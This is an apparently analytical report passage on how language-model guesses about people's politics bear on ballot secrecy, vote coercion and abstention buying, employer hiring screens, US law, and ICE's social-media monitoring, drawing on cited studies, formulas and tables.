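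An employer who wants to lay off political opponents may tolerate some wrong guesses, especially if the workers he loses by mistake are easy to replace. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, half of them supporters of each party, and the employer wants to lay off 50. If he chose at random, about 25 would be opponents. If he used a program that labels 80 percent of each side correctly, and laid off everyone it labeled an opponent, he would lay off 40 opponents and 10 people who agree with him.

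An accurate guess also makes deniability less useful, because a worker's claim about her vote protects her only if her boss might believe it. Given survey respondents' stated party and ideology, GPT-3 matched the reported votes of 97 percent of strong partisans. If a strong partisan said she had voted for the other side, few people would believe her, even though nobody could prove her wrong.

On this view, the secret ballot was a way to let people disagree with their landlords and employers without losing their homes or jobs. A worker whose boss fires her for her politics has lost that protection, even if her ballot stays secret.

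### Why a guess gives no hold over the vote

Staples, the overseer in Portland, got his crew's votes because each man knew that obeying would save his job. Suppose Staples had instead used a model to guess each man's politics from his letters. A man labeled an opponent would keep that label whether he obeyed or not. If he expected to lose his job either way, he would have no reason to change his vote and might have a new reason to vote against Staples's friends.

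A vote buyer has the same problem, because after the election he still can't tell whether the person he paid voted as she agreed to.

Political inference passes the test that cryptographers use for ballot secrecy, which is that an observer can't tell whether two voters swapped their votes. If Ann and Bob swap theirs, a model that guesses from their old posts still makes the same guess about each of them.

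Both arguments are sound, but they concern different harms. The first is about political retaliation, which means penalising people for their presumed beliefs. The second is about vote coercion, which means making a reward or penalty depend on how a person votes.

### How much pressure is on the voter?

A simple formula separates the two harms:

pressure = L × (A − F)

L is the size of the penalty. A is the chance that the voter suffers it if she votes against the boss's candidate, and F is the chance that she suffers it if she votes for him. Suppose a worker would lose $5,000 if her boss fired her:

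| How the boss decides | Chance of firing if she votes against | Chance of firing if she votes for | Pressure on her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| He watches her vote | 100% | 0% | $5,000 |
| He has a ballot record that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | $4,000 |
| He guesses from her old posts, which look hostile | 80% | 80% | $0 |
| He guesses from her old posts, which look friendly | 10% | 10% | $0 |

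The worker with hostile posts loses $4,000 on average, which is a serious harm, but she can't reduce it by voting differently. Even a model that was right about 99 percent of people would put no pressure on how they vote, as long as it relied on text they had already written.

This can be confusing because, if the boss's guesses are accurate, he would fire a larger share of the workers who voted against him than of those who voted for him. A worker who noticed the pattern might conclude that the boss could see the ballots and start voting to please him. She would be wrong, but her mistake would give him some of the power that Staples had.

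The pressure can also rise above zero if voting affects what someone writes later. A woman who backed the losing candidate may complain about the result online. If the risk of such complaints means that voting against her boss's wishes raises her chance of losing her job from 20 to 25 percent, the pressure is $250. She can bring it back to zero by voting as she likes and not posting about the result.

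Guesses are more dangerous when combined with leaked ballots. Suppose Ann and Bob vote one after the other, and their boss obtains both ballots without knowing whose is whose, as could happen to neighbors in the line in Georgia. Bob votes against the boss's candidate. If Ann does too, the two ballots expose them both. If she obeys, the boss sees one ballot against his candidate and tosses a coin to decide whom to fire. Disobeying therefore raises her chance of losing her job from 50 percent to 100 percent, which puts the pressure at $2,500. Now suppose the boss has also read their posts and feels sure that a single ballot against his candidate would be Bob's. Ann is then safe if she obeys, so the pressure on her doubles to $5,000. Without the leaked ballots, the guess would not have put any pressure on her.

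The same formula applies to speech. If the worker has an 80 percent chance of losing her job when she posts as usual and a 20 percent chance when she posts nothing, the pressure to stop posting is $3,000. Avoiding political subjects might not be enough, because people are bad at judging which remarks a model can use to infer their politics. Inference therefore gives people a reason to say less, but not to vote differently.

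### How party machines judged votes

A political machine is a party organisation that trades food, jobs and favors for votes. Long before language models, political scientists puzzled over why machines have survived in many countries with secret ballots. Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, asked why voters don't take the gift and vote as they please. She argued that local party workers are the voters' neighbors, and infer their votes from what they know about their jobs, families and opinions.

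Stokes modelled this as a bargain repeated at every election. Let g be what a voter loses, in money terms, by voting for the machine and not for the party she prefers, and let b be the value of the gift. If she breaks the bargain, the machine finds out with probability p and never gives her anything again. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the next election's gift compared with this one's. In these terms, she keeps the bargain if:

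g ≤ λ × b, where λ = pβ ÷ (1 − β + pβ)

If the gift is worth $20 and the discount factor β is 0.9, a party machine that always catches cheats can buy the vote of anyone who would lose up to $18 by switching parties. A machine that catches only one cheat in ten can still buy the vote of anyone who would lose up to about $9.50, because a cheat risks losing every future gift. If the machine never catches cheats, it can buy only the votes of people who don't care which party wins.

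Even poor detection gives the machine a lot of power in this model, which seems to favor the pessimists, but the model assumes that the machine never punishes someone who kept the bargain. A machine that relied on old posts would cut off obedient voters as often as disobedient ones with similar posts. Obeying would then do nothing to protect a voter's next gift, so λ would fall to zero. As with the worker and her boss, only the difference between the chance of being cut off after disobeying and the chance after obeying matters.

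Neighbors had better evidence than old posts provide, because they could also watch people after the vote. One Argentine organiser told Stokes's team that a neighbor who had voted against the party couldn't look you in the eye on election day. A second organiser replied "He's dead. He died, forever" when asked how she treated someone she suspected of voting for another party.

Stokes distinguishes what voters do from their type, meaning how far they lean towards or away from the party machine. Language models can help estimate type. In her model, the machine should give gifts to people who lean slightly against it, rather than to loyal supporters, who will vote for it anyway, or firm opponents, whom it can't afford to buy. One party worker in Argentina had ten bags of food for about 40 voters, so she had to choose carefully. A language model could help her choose, though such models are least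 accurate at predicting the votes of people near the middle.

Stokes tested the theory with a survey of 1,920 Argentine voters in December 2001 and January 2002. Parties there printed their own ballots, and voters could bring one from a party worker or pick one up in the booth. A poor voter who used a ballot from a party worker had an estimated 13 percent chance of receiving a gift and being swayed by it, compared with 7 percent for a similar voter who took a ballot from the booth. Gifts were also more common in smaller towns, where people know more about one another.

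The ballot result is evidence about seeing votes more than about guessing them, because a party worker who hands a voter a ballot and walks her to the booth has a good idea of what she will cast. The small-town result fits inference better, but it could also be that party machines can deliver food more easily there.

*Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (Nichter 2008) offers an explanation that doesn't require a party to learn how anyone voted. A party can use gifts to get its less reliable supporters to the polls. It needs to know whom they support and whether they turned out, but it can trust them to choose its candidate. Nichter argues that the Argentine survey fits this pattern better than it fits vote buying. Nearly 60 percent of the people who received gifts called the Peronist party, the country's main political machine, "good", which counts against the theory that gifts go to mild opponents.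 But only 10 percent called it "very good", so the party wasn't mainly rewarding its greatest admirers either.

### Paying opponents to stay at home

A party can also pay or threaten likely opponents to stay at home, and it can check afterwards whether they did, because turnout is often public. The difference in the formula is then 1, just as it was under open voting. The party uses the guess to choose its targets and the turnout record to enforce the deal, and neither step reveals a ballot.

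This is called abstention buying, and it depends heavily on the quality of the guess. Suppose a party pays $20 each to 100 people who would otherwise have voted, and all of them stay at home. If the party's guesses are right for 77 percent of them, the opposing side loses 77 votes and the party loses 23 of its own:

| What the party knows about its targets | Opponents kept at home | Own voters kept at home | Net gain | Cost per vote gained |
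|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in an evenly divided town | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| A guess that is right 77% of the time | 77 | 23 | 54 | $37 |
| Party membership, with 95% loyalty | 95 | 5 | 90 | $22 |

With no information about its targets, the party would waste its money. Even with the guess, it would waste some on people who never meant to vote. If only 60 of the 100 would have voted, the cost per vote gained would rise from $37 to about $62.

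In New York, the secret ballot may have shifted some bribery from buying votes to paying people not to vote. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysed election stories in its newspapers to find out why fewer people voted around the turn of the century. One theory was that bribery had inflated rural turnout and the secret ballot then reduced bribery. But after the reform, when party workers could no longer check how a bribed person had voted, more of the newspaper reports described payments to keep people away from the polls.

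Those newspapers were partisan, and editors may have started looking for a trick that everyone was talking about. Cox and Kousser concluded that neither corruption nor a general loss of interest in politics alone explained the fall in turnout well, and proposed a combination. Their study is good evidence that abstention buying took place under a secret ballot, but it can't show how many votes the practice removed.

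*Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* presents a theoretical model in which secrecy changes what a vote buyer pays for. When votes are visible, the buyer can pay people to abstain, but this is never the best use of the money, presumably because switching a vote moves the margin by two and an abstention moves it by only one. When votes are secret, the buyer does best by paying lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to stay home. In this model, the secret ballot increases the share of people who don't act on their real preferences, and it may make an election cheaper to buy. The result assumes that the buyer knows who is lukewarm, which political inference might reveal.

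Paying opponents to stay home has practical limits. *The Machine Works* notes that political machines often give gifts to their own supporters instead, plausibly because getting a supporter to the polls costs less than keeping an opponent away and is less likely to lead to prosecution. An opponent offended by the offer can report it, and a wrong guess may send the offer to a supporter. Where voting is compulsory, the buyer may also have to cover the fine, which raises the price.

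Threats cost less than payments, and they can work even on people the model has misjudged. A supporter wrongly marked as an opponent would find the threat just as frightening and may also stay at home, in which case the coercer would lose her vote. Closing the turnout records would help, although a local boss could still post someone outside the polling station to see who votes.

### Voters who think someone can look

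These calculations use the true chances of a penalty, but voters act on what they believe the chances are. If a worker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her boss can see her ballot, his $5,000 threat puts $1,500 of pressure on her vote, even if he can't see it.

Many Americans have doubted that their votes are secret. Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019), in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, analysed a national survey of 2,876 adults from December 2010. When asked whether votes are kept secret, about 12 percent said no. But 36 percent thought it would not be difficult for politicians, union officials or employers to find out how they had voted. Of the in-person voters who were asked, 36 percent believed that elected officials could look up their choices.

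Some doubts about ballot secrecy came from confusion. Six percent of in-person voters said they had written their name on the ballot, and 11 percent said it had other information that could identify them. People who had never voted had the most doubts.

Doubts about ballot secrecy may also affect how people vote. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012) found that social forces seemed to have a greater effect on the vote choices of people who had these doubts. This is only a correlation, and people who worry about what others think may be more likely both to doubt secrecy and to vote as others do.

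Experiments give firmer evidence about turnout. Before the 2010 election, Connecticut's secretary of state sent letters to randomly selected registered voters. Some letters explained how the law and the voting process keep ballots secret, while a comparison group received election mail that didn't mention secrecy. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2011) found that the letters about secrecy raised turnout among people with no record of voting but made no apparent difference to people who had voted before.

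The team then tested similar letters from private groups. *Ballot Secrecy Concerns and Voter Mobilization* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2014) covers Wisconsin's vote on whether to remove its governor, *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) covers six states, and *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) covers Mississippi. All the results below are for registered people who had not voted before:

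| Election | Sender | People in the study | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2010 | State official | 69,488 | +3.8 points |
| Wisconsin, 2012 | Private group | 10,200 | +1.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Six states, 2014, mainly under 55 | Private group | 281,929 | +1 point |
| Six states, 2014, 55 and over | Private group | 32,978 | No effect found |
| Mississippi, 2014 | Private group | 12,738 | No effect found |

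The Connecticut experiment is the best test of whether secrecy matters, because its comparison group also received official mail about the election. In the other experiments, the comparison group received nothing, so the letters may have worked just as reminders. In the six states, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of the secrecy letters from the effect of more ordinary encouragement to vote. Any effect would have been hard to find in Mississippi, because only 1.4 percent of the comparison group voted and the state had no close major race.

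In Connecticut, 28 to 41 percent of the original gain remained two years later. A single letter therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on some people, perhaps because it changed their beliefs about the ballot or because voting once made it a habit.

These experiments tried to reassure people, but the opposite message could do harm. For example, a boss could tell his workers that an AI system had worked out how they voted. They might believe him, especially if they had heard that such systems can guess a person's party. No one seems to have tested whether news that AI can infer people's politics makes them doubt that their ballots are secret, so the size of this risk is unknown.

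### What people stop reading and saying

Researchers use the term "chilling effect" for people avoiding lawful activity because they fear being watched. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney looked for one on Wikipedia after June 2013, when the press revealed how widely the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. He examined traffic to articles about terrorism, which readers might worry about having opened. He fitted one trend line to traffic before the revelations and another to traffic after, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the revelations.

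The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, reports that views fell at once by more than 30 percent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) notes that the fall was steeper for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive. This makes fear of surveillance a more convincing explanation. Combined counts of desktop and mobile readers go back only to 2015, so they can't show whether some readers had moved to phones, but a gradual move wouldn't produce a sudden drop. However, the study had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard the news, and it measured what people read, not what they wrote.

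Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University studied something closer to political speech. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq and examined their willingness to speak out. Most participants supported or tolerated government surveillance. When these people thought the government was watching, they were more willing to speak if they believed most others agreed with them, and less willing if they believed they were in the minority. The sample was small, and people don't always do what they say they would, but the result suggests that surveillance may silence unpopular views more than popular ones.

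Finding out whether people get used to being watched requires following them over time, as Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) did in *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*. Dataveillance is the automated collection and analysis of the data people leave behind. People in the treatment group remained less comfortable than the comparison group with searching for information, voicing opinions and disclosing things about themselves, and the gap for disclosure grew over time. This suggests the effect doesn't soon wear off, although people who feel less comfortable don't always say less.

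None of these studies told people that a model would infer their politics. People might worry less about an employer doing this than about NSA surveillance, or they might worry more, since their employer has more power over their daily lives. The chilling effect could also be broader, because workers can't be sure which posts are safe, whereas a reader who fears a terrorism watchlist can avoid a few articles.

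### The case for voting in public

Some philosophers think that secrecy shields voters from scrutiny they should face. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is a trust, not a private possession, because it gives a person power over others. He thought that voters, like jurors, had no right to decide according to what suited them personally, and that voting should therefore take place "under the eye and criticism of the public". He accepted that secrecy was justified where a few powerful people could dictate votes, but he believed this danger was fading in Britain and voters' own selfishness had become the greater one.

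Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the argument for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to think hard about hers. If her neighbors could see her choice, she would want to be able to defend it, and this might lead her to consider what is good for everyone. Brennan and Pettit recognized that open voting carries real risks of bribery and intimidation, and their argument works only where a society can keep those risks low.

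That condition is hard to meet. Mill wrote eleven years before the Ballot Act, and landlords and employers were still pressuring voters when Parliament passed it. Staples stood over his road crew nearly two decades after Mill's book. A law could ban such threats, but an employer can always give another reason for firing someone.

Mill had the general public in mind as the people watching an open vote, but those most interested in a particular woman's vote are likely to be her husband, her boss and her neighbors, who may care less about the common good than about whether she agrees with them. Dowling and colleagues describe a field experiment in which more private polling places made voters feel their choices were more secret. Most of the effect was among people whose views were in the minority locally, who would also have the most to fear from an open vote.

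Annabelle Lever, in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007), challenges the idea that voters owe anyone an account of their votes. A member of parliament votes in public because she acts for her constituents, who need to know whether to re-elect her. An ordinary voter has the same small share of power as every other voter, and nobody should be able to take it away because she uses it badly. She can still explain her choice, but she doesn't have to be articulate or brave to vote.

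Even someone who accepts Mill's argument for open voting has little reason to welcome political inference. Open voting is supposed to improve people's choices because others will see them. A guess based on a woman's old posts stays the same whether she votes selfishly or for the common good, so it gives her no reason to choose more carefully. People may also judge her for a vote she never cast, without her knowing or being able to answer them.

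## What could an employer do with inferred politics?

An employer could use a language model to infer applicants' politics from their writing, then reject those it labels as political opponents. Most private employers in the United States could do this legally, and the rejected applicants would probably never find out. Experiments show that some employers already discriminate against applicants whose résumés reveal their politics. No one seems to have publicly documented an employer doing this based on a language model's guess, though the practice would leave little evidence.

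### Posts, messages and "culture fit"

Social media is the most obvious source of information about an applicant's politics. According to *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates’ Social Media*, advice from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, about 70 percent of employers look at applicants' profiles. Some AI tools read the posts and predict traits such as teamwork, adaptability and openness. Psychologists have often found that people who score high on openness tend to be more liberal, so an employer who selects for openness may also be selecting liberals, even if the tool never mentions politics.

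Workers also write emails and chat messages on their employer's systems, and American employers can usually read them. Even someone who stays off social media has to write these. An employer could easily give the messages to a language model and ask about the writer's politics, but there seems to be no public record of one doing so.

An employer could use inferred politics to judge "culture fit", a vague term for how well someone suits a workplace's habits and values. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) calls scoring culture fit "scientifically and ethically fraught", partly because it is often unclear whether the inferred traits are valid.

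Suppose a company uses a model to score how closely each applicant's writing resembles that of its best employees. If most of those employees favor one party, words common among that party's supporters may raise an applicant's score. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) examined nearly 300,000 company descriptions and found that, within the same industry, companies with more Democrats were more likely to use words such as "community", "empower" and "impact". If applicants' writing follows the same pattern, a cover letter about empowering a team could score well at one firm and badly at another, even if nobody at either firm mentioned a party.

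Recruiters who check profiles by hand can make the same mistake. NC State University's *Study Highlights Pitfalls Associated With ‘Cybervetting’ Job Candidates* gives the example of family Christmas photos, which look harmless but mostly come from Christians.

### One application, from posts to rejection

Suppose Maya applies to be a scheduler at a construction company. The company pays a vendor to rank its 300 applicants with a language model.

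| Step | What happens | Who could detect the politics |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The vendor finds Maya's posts about her electric car, a Taylor Swift concert and a food bank | Nobody yet |
| Description | The model writes that she is "civic-minded, with progressive instincts" | The vendor, if it saves the text |
| Score | The model compares her with the company's best schedulers and gives her 2.5 out of 5 for fit | Someone who can rerun the model with altered posts |
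| Ranking | The recruiter reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores | The recruiter, by asking what went into the score |
| Rejection | Maya receives a form letter | Maya has nothing to go on |

The model infers her politics when it describes her, and this is recorded only because the vendor asked for a description. If the model scored the posts directly, it might never produce a political word. Tam's study of a small Llama model found information about party inside the model that didn't appear in its answers. The vendor could still check for such an inference by replacing the Taylor Swift concert with a country singer's and seeing whether the score changed.

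Models react to clues about a writer's identity without being asked to. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing changed the models' answers, and that models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants. It didn't test whether signs of an applicant's party had the same effect.

Human review might not help Maya much. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review. But in the university's experiment on racial bias, reviewers followed the AI's recommendations unless the bias was obvious. A political bias could be harder to spot, because the recruiter usually wouldn't know which party each applicant supports.

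A wrong guess could also hurt her applications to other companies if they use the same vendor. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than they would have been if each employer had decided independently.

### Does politics affect hiring?

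To test whether employers discriminate, researchers send them fictitious résumés from equally qualified applicants. Gift and Gift (2014), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, sent 1,200 résumés to 400 job listings in two American counties, one strongly Republican and one strongly Democratic. Each listing received one résumé that mentioned work on John McCain's presidential campaign, one that mentioned work on Barack Obama's, and one that mentioned a trade organisation instead. The table shows how many led to a callback, such as an invitation to an interview:

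| Politics on the résumé | Republican county | Democratic county |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| None | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Democratic | 14.1% | 10.1% |

In the Republican county, a Democrat had to send about seven résumés to get one callback, and a Republican five. The 2.4-point gap between the parties in the Democratic county amounts to only about five callbacks if half the listings came from each county, so the result for both counties combined is more reliable. It shows that applicants from the locally unpopular party did significantly worse than those who mentioned no party, while belonging to the popular party gave no clear advantage. All the fictitious applicants were college-educated men with names most people would take to be white, and both counties were fairly urban.

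Sinclair and Granberg (2026), in *Political discrimination in hiring*, ran a much larger test in Sweden, sending 11,461 applications after the 2022 election. Naming a party lowered the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points. The penalty affected applicants on both the left and the right, though on the right it fell mainly on those who named the populist Sweden Democrats. It appeared only in urban areas, and Arab men did better when they named a party.

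The Swedish result suggests that some employers dislike applicants who bring up politics at all. Maya didn't bring it up, so that part of the penalty might not apply to her. There is little evidence from elsewhere. Moens, a researcher at Ghent University, notes that a meta-analysis of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 included only one field experiment on political affiliation.

These experiments show what employers do when they know an applicant's politics. Usually they don't know, and many employees can't even name their coworkers' parties, according to a survey that Chinoy and Koenen cite. Political inference would give a biased employer that information.

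However, employers' bias may not be the main reason that colleagues tend to share a party. Chinoy and Koenen linked public LinkedIn profiles to voter records for 34.5 million American workers and found that a partisan's coworkers were 10 percent more likely to share the partisan's party than local numbers would predict. If local numbers predicted that 50 of 100 coworkers would share it, about 55 would. After the researchers accounted for each worker's background, occupation, industry and exact neighborhood, the excess fell to 3.7 percent.

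Workers' choices could explain much of this sorting. In a survey experiment, the median Democrat would give up 2.9 percent of their salary for a job advertised in liberal language, and the median Republican would give up 2.4 percent to avoid one. Chinoy and Koenen calculated that preferences of this size could produce roughly as much sorting as they observed. A mostly Republican workforce is therefore weak evidence that the boss rejects Democrats. The calculation doesn't rule out discrimination, though, because Chinoy and Koenen didn't measure employers' preferences in the same way.

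The researchers also found a voting record for 40 percent of public LinkedIn profiles, so an employer with a voter file may not need a language model.

### What screening companies say they sell

Some companies openly offer to find applicants' political posts. Ferretly, which screens social media for employers, lists a "Politics/Government" flag on its help page *Behavioral Attributes*, alongside flags for threats, nudity and drugs. The flag covers posts about politicians, policies or the political process, on topics such as abortion, immigration and the environment. Clients can also add up to 500 keywords, which could presumably include a candidate's name.

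*Surfacing Political Speech with Social Media Screening* is a sales pitch for Ferretly's screening service by Frankos, a vice president at the company. It recommends that employers check applicants' "visible stance" on elections and the Israel–Hamas war, and monitor existing employees too. Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* also promotes the service as a way to improve culture fit.

The label can cover very different posts. Ferretly's *Reframing Background Checks with Behavioral Analysis* explains that the company removed its category for extremism and terrorism and moved some of that content into Politics/Government. A recruiter therefore couldn't tell from a count of political flags whether an applicant had praised a violent group or complained about environmental rules. The recruiter would have to read the posts, and would then probably learn which political side the applicant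 was on.

Other companies treat political content differently. Global Background Screening lists "Political Speech" among its risk factors. Fama tells clients that it generally doesn't flag mainstream political beliefs. Rogers writes in *Social Media Screening* that the screening company Social Intelligence flags a political post only if it also contains something racist, violent, illegal or sexually explicit.

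All these companies describe searching for things people said. None mentions inferring a person's party from posts about cars or concerts, so their descriptions document political screening but not political inference.

### The case against Eightfold

Eightfold sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers include Microsoft and Morgan Stanley. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that the company secretly gathers applicants' social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5. Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years but says she got no interviews for jobs she applied to through Eightfold.

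The complaint describes two features that could let politics affect an applicant's score. The score depends partly on how closely the applicant's profile matches those of the hiring manager and high-performing employees. Eightfold's privacy policy also covers inferences about applicants' "predispositions, behavior, attitudes" and other characteristics. But the plaintiffs are suing under consumer-protection laws, not over political discrimination, so the case is not evidence that Eightfold scores anyone's politics.

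Eightfold denies the central allegation, saying it does "not scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). It also denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources in a court filing (summarised in MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). But according to the complaint, the company's own privacy policy names LinkedIn and GitHub as sources. A judge heard arguments about dismissing the case on 4 August but had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) summarised it.

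Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer who plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give them a copy, and that person can dispute errors in it. If the Act covers AI scores, Maya might get to see the words "progressive instincts". The Act only covers reports from outside companies, so it wouldn't help her if the construction company had read her posts itself.

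### Pressure on people who already have the job

Employers also try to influence the politics of their current workers. In surveys for his book *Politics at Work* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that about one in four American workers said their employer had tried to involve them in politics. Much of this was ordinary persuasion, such as encouragement to vote or contact a legislator, but some workers reported warnings about jobs.

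A boss can send such messages to everyone without knowing anybody's politics. If he inferred their politics, he could encourage only likely supporters to vote and send warnings only to likely opponents. Fewer people would see the warnings, and those who did might not realise that their colleagues had received something else. This use is possible but undocumented.

### What US law allows

No general federal law stops a private employer from rejecting someone because of her politics. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws add traits such as age and disability. An employer therefore takes a bigger legal risk by acting on a guess about someone's religion than by acting on a guess about her party. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for rejecting a Muslim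 applicant over her headscarf even if it only suspected that she wore it for religious reasons.

Federal law makes it a crime to threaten people in order to interfere with their vote in a federal election, so it is much stricter about vote coercion than about political retaliation. Inferring employees' politics makes retaliation easier but does little to help an employer coerce their votes.

Government employers face tighter limits because the First Amendment binds them. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that they can't base hiring on party affiliation unless it is a proper requirement for the job, as it is for some policymaking posts. Ferretly also markets its AI screening service to government agencies, which must follow this rule.

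An employer can also break the rule by acting on a wrong guess. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a New Jersey police officer picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors thought he supported the candidate and demoted him. The Supreme Court ruled that he could sue even though he hadn't been campaigning, because the legality of the demotion depended on the city's reason for it.

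Some states also restrict private employers, but their laws often fit inferred politics badly:

- California bars employers from adopting policies that control workers' political activities or affiliations, and from using the threat of dismissal to influence their political actions. It also protects applicants from retaliation for political activity. An applicant might have to show that the employer had a policy and that the rejection was more than one manager's whim. She could argue that software applied to every applicant amounts to a policy.
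- New York bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of lawful political activities outside work. But the statute defines these as running for office, campaigning for a candidate or raising political funds. Someone whose posts merely sound conservative may have done none of them.
- Washington, D.C., bans employment discrimination based on political affiliation itself, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a party.

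California also prohibits employers from asking applicants for their personal social media (Young, 2026, *Critical Points to Consider Before Checking Applicants’ Social Media*). Employers can still search for public posts.

Newer state laws on AI in hiring mostly concern traits that discrimination law already protects, but some could help applicants find out how they were assessed. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers using certain AI hiring tools to tell applicants what kinds of personal data the tools analyse and how they assess it, according to Epstein Becker Green. A notice that mentions "public posts" and "culture fit" would give Maya a reason to ask questions, though it might not mention politics.

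### Why a rejected applicant could seldom prove it

Even where the law protects an applicant, she has to connect her rejection to her politics, which would be hard. In Gift and Gift's study, about 86 of every 100 Democratic résumés sent in the Republican county got no callback, compared with 83 of every 100 that mentioned no party. If discrimination caused the difference, politics explains only about 3 of those 86 rejections. Researchers could detect this pattern by sending hundreds of résumés, but a single Democrat who got no callback probably wouldn't have gotten one even if her résumé had mentioned no party.

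Inference makes her case even harder. An applicant who listed campaign work can at least show that the employer knew about it. Maya would have to show that a model inferred her politics from unrelated posts and that this lowered her score. The company can truthfully say that nobody asked about her party and give another reason, such as that the people it interviewed had stronger experience. She would need the vendor's records to dispute that, but she may not know the vendor exists.

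Courts sometimes accept that one fact can stand in for another. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge let an applicant pursue a claim that hiring software had treated gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Federal law protects disabled applicants, but it has no equivalent protection for party affiliation in private jobs.

Statistics could help if enough applicants joined together. American regulators look for racial bias by checking whether a tool recommends one group less than 80 percent as often as the most favored group. Stanford HAI found that 26 percent of Black applicants had applied for positions where the hiring tool it studied failed this test. Pooling all the positions hid the bias, because the tool favored different groups for different jobs. Pooling could also hide a political slant if a tool favored liberals at charities and conservatives at oil companies.

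Finding it would also require knowing the applicants' parties, which employers have little reason to record. Researchers could link applicants to voter files, as Chinoy and Koenen did with LinkedIn profiles, but they would need the vendor's cooperation or a court order to get the scores. The clearest evidence would be a saved instruction telling the model to identify Democrats or Republicans, but an employer who asked only for "culture fit" would have none.

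## What could a government or a campaign do with inferred politics?

A government could use guesses about people's politics to decide whom to watch, question, keep out of the country or lock up. A campaign could use them to decide whom to contact and what to say. Governments already use AI to monitor political speech, but in most documented cases they were looking for people who had openly criticised them, which takes little inference. For campaigns, the largest experiment so far found that tailoring an argument to each voter added little to its effect.

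Officials can find critics, infer the views of people who have kept quiet, and act against either group. Suppose a man posts that the border police are thugs. An official could find him with a keyword search, though a language model copes better with sarcasm, slang and foreign languages. His sister posts only about her garden, so a search for critics would miss her, but a model infers that she probably opposes the government too. The official might then refuse to renew both their passports.

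### ICE and its critics

In May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, asked contractors to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. The Christian Science Monitor and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center published an investigation of the plan on 1 December 2026. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), contractors were to send ICE daily summaries of negative references to the agency, judge whether each post about it was favorable, unfavorable or neither, and follow how a user's mood, subjects and rate of posting changed over periods as long as several months. In September 2025 a Virginia company called Amivero won the work, under an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years.

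ICE gives safety as its reason. In an undated statement of objectives for a similar contract, it wrote that online threats had grown into "physical attacks on ICE facilities and the homes of ICE employees". Its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), says death threats against officers have risen by 8,000 percent since Donald Trump returned to office. But YAC News reports that DHS wouldn't give the yearly count behind that figure, so the rise could be from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. DHS denies suppressing speech or conducting mass surveillance, and according to ICE's privacy assessment, the agency's tools search for keywords linked to threats.

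In its statement of objectives, ICE asked for reports giving the total number of "negative references to ICE", as well as separate totals for threats against its leaders, employees and facilities. The Intercept, which reported on the agency's contract documents, warned that the search could also pick up people who merely criticised ICE. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, believes that ICE is using the threats as an excuse to pursue people whose opinions it dislikes.

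Most of this work is finding critics, which takes little inference because someone who insults ICE has already stated a view of it. But ICE also asked for work that does require inference, including psychological profiles and an analysis of whether people who make threats have a "proclivity for violence". The evidence could include empathy with a group that has "violent tendencies", so a contractor might have to guess at someone's sympathies. In the document, ICE didn't ask for anyone's party or for the views of people who have never mentioned ICE. It also limited contractors to publicly accessible sources and barred them from interacting with the people they watch.

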